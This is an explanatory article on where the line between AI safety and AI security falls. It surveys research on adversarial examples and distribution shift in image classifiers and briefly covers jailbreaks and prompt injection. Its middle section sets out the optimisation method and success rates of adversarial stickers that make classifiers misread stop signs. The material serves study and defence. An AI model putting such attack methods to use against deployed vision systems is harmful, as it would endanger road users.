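# AI safety and AI security in taxonomies of machine learning hazards

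## What safety, security, hazard and robustness mean

AI safety and AI security are two fields of research and regulation. Broadly, people who work on AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and people who work on AI security try to protect AI systems, and the safeguards around them, against deliberate attack. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a model learns statistical patterns from examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. Such models can fail by accident or under attack, and researchers, standards bodies and legislators disagree about which failures belong to which field. Some authors limit AI safety to unintended harm, while others also include attacks and misuse. Some public institutions also use "AI security" for risks that AI poses to national security.

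A self-driving car might drive through a stop sign because its image classifier, the model that labels what the camera records, has labelled the sign a speed limit. Snow over half the sign could cause this error, and so could a sticker designed to cause it, as researchers have shown with real signs. The car's behaviour and the danger to a pedestrian at the crossing are the same in both cases, but different people might be suited to fixing the problem. For the snow, the obvious candidates are the engineers who collected the training images, or perhaps the road authority, which could clear the sign. For the sticker, the manufacturer might prefer people who study attackers, and they would also want to know what else an attacker with a printer could do to the car.

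### Hazard, risk and threat

Safety engineers had a vocabulary for such questions long before machine learning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that AI researchers use its terms interchangeably, and restated their meanings in the fields they come from. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability that the hazard occurs with the severity of its consequences. In one of her examples, the hazard is bias against some groups in a language model's output. She rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as occasional, meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, and the two ratings together give the risk.

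A threat is a possible event, usually caused by an attacker, that would damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties on which information security is based. Confidentiality means secrecy, integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, and availability means access for those entitled to it.

In this vocabulary, the snow-covered sign is a hazard and the person with the sticker poses a threat. But Khlaaf notes that a threat can also lead to a hazard or count as one. She infers that when harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can often include the security analysis. She does not think the reverse works, because a method for protecting a system from outsiders is poorly suited to finding out how the system affects them.

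Khlaaf also distinguishes failure from harm. A system fails when it can no longer perform a required function within its specified limits. A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign has failed, but it may not have harmed anyone. A system can also do harm while meeting its specification. In Khlaaf's example, a driving system has a functional requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, speed up or corner at more than two metres per second squared. She likewise objects to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values, because a system can be exactly what people wanted and still injure bystanders.

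### Robustness and how systems lose it

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions change, whether the change is accidental or deliberate.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An example is using a classifier in winter after training it on summer photographs of clean signs. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe two sources of distribution shift: rare events missing from the training data, and gradual changes in the world after training.

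An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic cases, the alteration is a faint pattern that leaves the picture looking normal to a person. A sticker placed on a road sign to fool a car's classifier is a cruder version. To say whether a classifier withstands such inputs, an engineer needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The sticker's designer wants the car to miss the sign, may or may not have a copy of the classifier, and can touch the sign but not the car's software. Without such limits, a claim of robustness has no definite meaning, because an unrestricted attacker could always succeed by removing the sign.

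Language models, which generate text, bring two further terms. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a language model to do what its safeguards forbid. Prompt injection consists of instructions placed in a model's input, often in outside material such as a web page, that make the model act against its user or developer. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include jailbreaks.)

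Qi and colleagues sort attacks on AI by the three properties of information security. Extracting private records from a trained model violates confidentiality. Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and poisoned training data violate integrity, because they let outsiders manipulate how the system performs its function. Attackers reduce availability by flooding a service with requests or feeding it "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible.

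Disagreement over the boundary between AI safety and AI security starts with robustness, because the term covers both accidental and deliberate causes of failure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness, assurance (whether human operators can analyse and understand a system) and specification (whether its behaviour matches the designer's intentions). In the same series of briefs, it treats adversarial examples as a key concept of AI safety, under robustness. Qi and colleagues treat them as a security problem. Both describe the attack correctly but draw the line between the two fields differently.

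### Two rules for drawing the line

One way to distinguish AI safety from AI security is by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. By these definitions, the snow is a safety problem and the sticker is a security problem. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she, unlike noise, can adapt to it by computing a new checksum for the altered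 text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

The rival rule separates safety from security by the direction of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes a short formulation of it from the critical systems specialists Bloomfield and Rushby: in their field's classical usage, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security the harm the environment does to the system. Khlaaf draws much the same distinction, as do Qi and colleagues.

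The two rules often agree. A thief who copies a model's training data acts on purpose and harms the system's owner from outside, so the theft is a security matter under both rules.

| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow hides a stop sign and the car hits someone | Safety | Safety |
| A sticker makes the car misread the sign and it hits someone | Security | Security first, then safety |
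| A swindler asks a chatbot for a fraudulent email and gets it | Security | Safety |
| A flood shuts down the computers that run a model | Safety | Security, on Khlaaf's wording |

The direction rule splits the sticker accident into two events. Someone outside corrupts the car's reading of the sign, and then the car harms someone outside. Qi and colleagues describe this causal chain in general terms and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. The swindler's request is a clearer case of disagreement, because he intends harm, but the chatbot works as its developers built it and the harm falls on someone outside the system. Qi and colleagues accordingly treat malicious use as a direct breach of the safety objective, and bring in security only when the user has to get past a safeguard.

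Whether a flood counts as a security problem depends on how security is defined. Khlaaf writes that security guards a system against "often adversarial environmental agents or conditions", and a flood is a condition that can destroy availability. Read strictly, the phrase would also cover snow in front of a camera, which she is unlikely to mean. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a malicious outsider, but that makes intent part of the definition again, so their rule combines intent with the source of the threat.

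Intent is also a difficult criterion to apply. A teenager who puts a band's logo on a stop sign acts deliberately but does not intend to affect any car. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area, citing casual users who provoke AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Lin and colleagues apply their own rule inconsistently. In their comparison of chatbot problems, they class preventing the generation of "inherently harmful instructions" as safety, but preventing deliberate misuse to write malicious code as security. An engineer reading one line of a chat log could not always tell which category applied.

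The direction rule requires a decision about where the system ends, and that boundary is partly a choice. The sticker's designer never touches the car, so the result counts as damage to the system only if reading the world correctly is treated as part of the system. Qi and colleagues treat it that way when they refer to the integrity of a model's inferences, which seems reasonable for a classifier.

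### What one protects, and against whom

Qi and colleagues build the direction rule into a framework with four dimensions: the objective of protection, the threat model, the framing of the problem, and governance and liability. They ask communities to make sure that both safety and security objectives get attention, but not to adopt the same definitions.

Qi and colleagues contrast two objectives of protection, a system's surroundings and the system itself, and use the contrast to explain a disagreement about jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research point out that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are naive and impractical, so the attack poses little danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard itself needs protection, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, even if the bomb recipe is useless. They think the break is worth studying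 in isolation because later models may have more dangerous information to reveal. The argument relies on that forecast, since someone who expected models to stay harmless would have much less reason to care about the safeguard.

On threat models, they associate safety mainly with situations without an adversary and security with situations that have one. They therefore list distribution shift as a representative safety problem and adversarial examples as a security problem. They present this as a description of where research communities have put their effort, and say that safety researchers increasingly consider attackers.

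Separating safety from security affects how one should read a test result. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on inputs and outputs. Attackers get round both, but Qi and colleagues think that observers who therefore call the measures worthless are confusing safety with security. A filter that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm to ordinary users. A developer should report that such a filter is a decent safety measure but a poor security measure. Qi and colleagues count 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model, and none of the five concerns attacks on the model. Counting words is a rough method, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to style.

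### Average loss and maximum loss

The third dimension, problem framing, has a mathematical form. Engineers who want to reduce accidents usually choose a model's parameters, written θ, so as to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the correct label, and f_θ(x) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ is a number that is larger for worse errors, and 𝔼 is the average over D, the distribution that the inputs come from. Distribution shift means that the engineers minimised the loss over D, but the car now drives in some other distribution D′. Qi and colleagues point out that the safety training of language models has the same form. Developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model to be less likely to comply with them, which reduces the average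 loss over that fixed set.

An attacker does not draw inputs at random from D. He picks the worst one he can find. If A is the set of attacks open to him and L(θ, a) is the loss that attack a causes, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{a\in A}\; L(\theta, a)$$

The defender makes the largest loss that the attacker can force as small as possible. The threat model enters through A. Adversarial training, a well-known defence against adversarial examples, combines the two formulas:

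$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\,\right]$$

For each training image x, the engineers search the set S of permitted alterations for the δ that most worsens the model's performance, then adjust the parameters using the altered image. The formula still averages over ordinary images, but it scores each one under its worst permitted alteration. If S contains only δ = 0 (no alteration), the formula reduces to the first one. A model that does well on this formula is protected only against alterations in S, so good performance on faint pixel changes does not guarantee good performance on images with snow.

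Suppose a fleet of cars makes ten million sign-reading decisions a day, the classifier fails on one in a million, and every failure causes an accident. The expected number of accidents is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 a day. If the failures are independent, the count will stay between about four and sixteen on most days. This record is terrible but predictable, so the manufacturer can compare it with that of human drivers and measure whether the next version does better.

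Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic. Unlike the random wear of a mechanical part, they have a definite cause and recur whenever that cause does. A fixed classifier fails when a certain pattern appears before the camera, and the pattern happens to turn up in one image out of a million. An attacker who knows the pattern and can reproduce it can put it in front of a thousand cars and cause a thousand failures. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a fault that chance triggers once in a million times may be fully exploitable by someone who controls the trigger.

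Now let the engineers retrain the classifier and remove nine of every ten such patterns, all equally common. Accidents fall from ten a day to one, which is excellent progress by the first formula. An attacker who finds one of the surviving patterns still succeeds every time, and by the second formula nothing has improved. (The example is generous to him. Finding a pattern takes work, and one that fools a classifier on a screen may not survive rain and a bad camera angle.)

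Average-case evaluation measures how often a system fails on typical inputs, while worst-case evaluation tests whether any permitted input makes it fail. Verdicts on security therefore tend to be yes or no, and Qi and colleagues observe that researchers often lose confidence in a defence once a single attack adapted to it succeeds. Improving worst-case performance can also worsen average-case performance. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a car hardened against stickers may read clean signs slightly less well.

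### Regulators, older industries and languages with one word

The last dimension is governance and liability. In aviation, safety rules cover aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security means screening passengers, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting police on board. The two require different expertise and often different organisations, and rules for one do not automatically produce the other. Medical device makers in the United States already had to follow risk management rules for safety when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 telling them to consider cybersecurity as well. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

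Liability may also differ between safety and security failures. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats about unsettled US law, that a company which installs no safeguards could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. In the stop sign example, the manufacturer would then be less liable for the sticker than for the snow, although it could perhaps have prevented the failure in either case.

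Engineers argued over these terms well before anyone applied them to machine learning. Burns, McDermid and Dobson published *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* in 1992, which Qi and colleagues cite on how the two objectives interact. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They worried that engineers from different fields who design infrastructure together may wrongly believe they agree. According to Glesner, whose thesis examines a Belgian nuclear research centre and Belgian emergency management, the older literature distinguished the terms by where a danger came from and whether it was deliberate. The second criterion gradually absorbed the first and now dominates academic and everyday use. The meanings can still be reversed from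 one field to another. Electrical engineers call a grid secure when it can withstand sudden faults, which are mostly accidents.

The nuclear field has separated safety and security most formally. Nuclear safety deals with accidents and nuclear security with malicious acts, and governments have handled them in separate negotiations and treaties. Qi and colleagues report that in past efforts to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons, the United States often found it more feasible to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The attacks of September 2001 challenged this separation, since flying an airliner into a reactor could have the same effects as an accident. Glesner quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that the result is the same whether a chemical plant explodes by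 intent or by mistake. This is a good argument for planning emergency responses to accidents and attacks together, but it is weaker when applied to prevention, because a saboteur will look for weak points that nobody thought to guard.

Many languages have a single word for safety and security. Spiekermann lists German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, observed that the French *sécurité* confuses even well-informed readers. Chinese has *anquan* and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues see this as a diplomatic problem because a government could propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to include security, while its partners have learned from nuclear talks to expect the two to be separate. The translator behind ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* avoided choosing between them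 by printing both English words with a slash.

Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao*, a word familiar from the protection of people and buildings, for security, without changing the official names of laws and standards. He argues that using *anquan* for both could leave gaps in a review. For example, a carmaker might state that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, but an attacker could invalidate that claim by installing a forged software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the documents call both problems *anquan*, the reviewers may check that the list of hazards is complete but never ask for a threat model or for evidence that the car rejects forged updates.

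## Image classifiers: are adversarial examples and distribution shift one problem?

If a snow-covered sign and a stickered sign fooled a classifier for the same reason, it would matter less which one belongs to AI safety and which to AI security. Engineers could fix one fault and expect fewer failures of both kinds, and a test for attacks would also serve as a test for accidents. In the main experiments on this question, run between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that adversarial examples are closely connected to errors on images with random noise, but much more weakly to the image changes that occur in ordinary camera use.

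### Stickers on a real stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a real stop sign. They assumed that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier, and thought he could get something close to one by reverse-engineering a vehicle. He wants the classifier to read the sign as a particular speed limit, which is harder than causing any mistake at all.

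Earlier attacks changed every pixel of a digital picture by a tiny amount, which works badly on a street. A camera may not register so faint a pattern, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background. The pattern also has to keep working as the car approaches. The team therefore searched for the pattern δ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\right]$$

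The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, and the first term, with weight λ, keeps the pattern small. NPS is a "non-printability score", which rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot produce. In the last term, J is the loss measured against the attacker's target label y\*, so it is small when the classifier gives that wrong label. T_i tilts and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph x_i. The average covers photographs taken from many distances and angles, together with artificial changes in brightness and cropping. The attacker therefore has a distribution-shift problem too, because the sticker has to work from more than the spot where he designed it.

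To choose where to put the patches, the team first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few areas. They then placed the mask over those areas and shaped it like graffiti, which most people ignore.

They attacked two classifiers they had built. One recognized 17 common types of American road sign, with 91% accuracy on its test set. The other, trained mostly on German signs, had 95.7% accuracy. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the altered sign the label the attacker had chosen. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and counted a success only if the classifier had also labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove at up to 20 miles per hour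 and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a subtly altered sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | not given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are somewhat favorable to the attack because the experimenters cropped each picture by hand to put the sign where the pattern was designed to work. With rougher, partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. Some of the successes were narrow. For example, from five feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, the first classifier gave the speed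 limit a confidence of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30.

A classifier is also only part of a car's vision system, which must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to the YOLO detector. They did not settle whether the attack works for someone without a copy of the model.

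### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected more simply that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a carmaker needs a control system that can handle sign-reading errors safely anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it is worth making a classifier more resistant to faint patterns if it then misreads ordinary signs more often.

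Gilmer and colleagues also criticised research on defences more broadly. Well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly, as measured by a mathematical norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable, and found no compelling example. Spammers create their pictures from scratch. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most images it counts as a large change.

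Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less visible attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. This matters for the stop sign, since human drivers would notice a sign lying on the pavement, whereas graffiti can stay up for months. Their argument shows that most attackers are unlikely to choose stickers, but not that the classifier's error is harmless.

Such errors are also worth studying even if no attacker ever appears. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list three common motives for the research. Only the first, defending a system against people who gain from its mistakes, requires an attacker, and they concede in a footnote that few people have much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs.

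The second motive is to test the worst case. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. An engineer who tries a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search might find a failure. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of engineers who test a self-driving car against worst-case scenes even though they do not believe anyone would try to make it crash.

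The third motive is to measure the gap between machines and people. A classifier may beat humans on ordinary pictures but do no better than random guessing on pictures that an attacker has altered slightly. Carlini and colleagues infer that machines and people reach decisions in fundamentally different ways, and treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concluded that resistance to attack does not guarantee that a model sorts images as people do. The study used four attack-resistant classifiers to generate test images and evaluated 17 more from a public leaderboard.

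The second motive matters most for the boundary between safety and security, because it uses attacks to help prevent accidents. Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will either. But this applies only to the changes the adversary is allowed to make, so a search through faint pixel patterns provides evidence about accidents only to the extent that the changes that cause accidents resemble those patterns.

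### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The best evidence that the two problems resemble each other comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines how a classifier's error rate on a picture with random noise added relates to the distance between the clean picture and the nearest picture the classifier gets wrong. For a simple classifier, one of these quantities determines the other.

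Treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the pictures the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. A clean picture x₀ lies on the right side, at distance d from the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) the probability that it falls below t, the error rate μ in noise is

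$$\mu = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

The noise is much longer than the attacker's change. Each of the n pixel values adds about σ² to its squared length, so a typical noisy picture lies σ√n from the clean one. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, that distance is about 39. Random noise therefore moves the picture about 167 times as far as the attacker does, yet causes an error only once in a hundred tries, because nearly all of its length is in directions that don't affect the classifier's answer. If the attacker spread his 0.23 evenly over the picture, each value would change by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one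 brightness step in an ordinary image file. In this model, we should expect a classifier that makes occasional mistakes in noise to have adversarial examples.

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that most increases the loss. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest picture classified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label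 needed a distance of only 0.024, so the formula is best read as a guide to scale.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume a flat boundary. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the errors form. No classifier with that error rate can do better than one with a flat boundary. However, the theorem applies only to pictures that already contain noise and guarantees nothing about clean ones.

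The formula also quantifies the gap between average-case and worst-case progress. To increase the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level, engineers would have to cut the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to about three in ten million, a roughly 35,000-fold improvement. An attacker would then have to change the image only a little more than twice as much. Ford and colleagues did not come close to such a low error rate. A CIFAR-10 classifier they trained on noisy images (σ = 0.15) reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images and 77.5% on new ones with the same noise.

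If errors on adversarial examples and errors under distribution shift have one cause, a remedy for either should help with both. Ford and colleagues found that this held for noise and, to a lesser degree, for blur. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate on images with random noise as well as under attack, and training on noise made it moderately harder to attack. But both remedies reduced accuracy in fog and under changes of contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained classifier scored about 55%, against about 85% for an ordinary one. Training an ImageNet classifier on noise raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

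The fog results are a serious problem for the second motive that Carlini and colleagues gave. The classifier had become harder to attack with small changes to an image but more likely to fail in fog, so a carmaker that used attack tests as a substitute for weather tests would have chosen the classifier that performed worse in fog.

Some accidents look very much like attacks. Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy when they added severe noise to pictures directly in memory. The same network scored 10% on the published version of the test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the effect of the compression, which nobody designed to fool a classifier.

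### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different kind of common cause, in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

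$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change δ from the permitted set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features are useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

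To show that such textures exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels looked wrong. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then gave it the label "cat" in the training set. They trained a new classifier only on these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

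In a stricter version, every dog image was altered and relabelled as a cat, every cat image as some other fixed class, and so on. A classifier that learned what dogs look like from this set would call real dogs cats. The new classifier still labelled 43.7% of real images correctly, so it must have learned about cats from alterations that no person can see. The alterations therefore carried real information about cats, not just a quirk of the first classifier.

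Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images was considerably resistant to attack, so the weakness lies partly in the data. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, which helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another.

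This explanation has exceptions, some of which Ilyas and colleagues report themselves. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use fragile features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from leaked robust features. The stricter version of the experiment avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, which would place the fault in the network rather than the data. It attributes the errors to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal representation than that representation has dimensions.

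If a classifier relies on a faint texture, an attacker can reverse the texture on purpose, and a new camera might erase it by chance. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues test only the first case, so their account may not extend to accidents. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature which a tiny attack can flip need not be fragile under other shifts. For example, texture that a designed pattern reverses could survive blur or a change of contrast. The question matters in practice in medicine, where, as the title says, such features are everywhere.

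### One formula for both failures

Mathematicians can write both problems as one. In distributionally robust optimisation, engineers choose a set U of distributions that the system might meet, and train for the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\right]$$

If U contains only the training distribution D, the formula describes ordinary training, which minimizes average loss. If U contains every distribution that results from changing each picture in D slightly, the formula describes adversarial training. U can also be a list of conditions, such as clear weather and snow. For example, a classifier might misread 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in snow, with a tenth of the driving in snow. Its average error is 2.9%, but its score under this version of the formula is 20%, the error rate in snow, so engineers have to reduce errors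 in snow to improve the score.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) used the formula to give adversarial training a firmer theoretical basis. Its U is a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a certain distance of the training data. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average change to the pictures that would turn one into the other. The training procedure alters pictures in the direction that most increases the loss, with a penalty for each change, and it guarantees moderate robustness for smooth loss functions. The guarantee holds for any shift inside the ball, whether an attacker or the weather causes it.

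Whether this formula unites the two problems in practice depends on U, the set of changes it covers. If U is a ball around the original image, it must be very large to include snow on a sign, because snow changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. A ball that large also includes pictures whose correct label has changed, for instance from one speed limit to another, and no classifier can be right about both. Engineers who want protection from snow and from stickers therefore have to describe each separately in U, even though the formula uses the same notation for both.

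### How little carries over to new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested the connection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by running 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. In the synthetic conditions, a program had altered existing pictures with noise, blur, artificial fog or an adversarial attack. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from a new source. The most important natural test, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure for ImageNet. People do about equally well on the old and new sets, but every standard classifier in the study did worse on the new one.

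To compare classifiers fairly, Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose that one model drops from 80% on the old photographs to 75% on the new ones, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. They therefore fitted a curve β to 78 standard models, to predict the accuracy on new photographs from the accuracy on old ones. A model's effective robustness is its distance above this curve:

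$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Many models, including many of the 86 that researchers had built to be robust, had high effective robustness on synthetic tests, but this hardly carried over to ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so the first accounted for about 6% of the variation in the second. Robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

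Adversarial training helped with some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on neighbouring video frames, which look the same to people but often get different labels from a classifier. On two datasets of such frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an image and its adversarial version. But these models were less accurate to begin with. Among ResNet-50 models, the adversarially trained ones still did worse on the hardest frames than the ordinary one, by 8.5 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

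The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this set and beat its undefended counterpart by 5.7 points.

More training data gave the broadest benefit, but it was small and unreliable. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained on 300 million additional images reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same image collection had slightly negative effective robustness.

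The ImageNet-A test falls between attack and accident. Its photographs are unaltered, but they are adversarial in the sense that researchers selected them because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Weaker models scored close to chance on them, but for better models each point gained on ordinary ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were apparently hard mainly for models no better than that ResNet-50.

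These results are strong evidence against substituting one kind of test for another. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a remedy can fix one failure but not another even when both have the same cause. Adversarial training corrects a classifier's errors on images very close to the training images, but it has no obvious way to teach the classifier what a chair looks like from behind. Taori and colleagues worried that readers would take their study as a reason to stop work on adversarial examples, which they consider a security problem whether or not the results transfer.

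### A broken defence that still helped

Ford and colleagues used a benchmark from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Its authors, Hendrycks and Dietterich, wanted researchers to stop treating "robustness" as another word for resistance to attack. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs, whereas research on attacks looks at the worst case.

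By one measure, years of progress in image recognition did little to improve robustness itself. From AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. The error rate on corrupted images also fell, but mostly because ResNet-50 was more accurate overall. Corruption reduced its accuracy by about as much as it had reduced AlexNet's.

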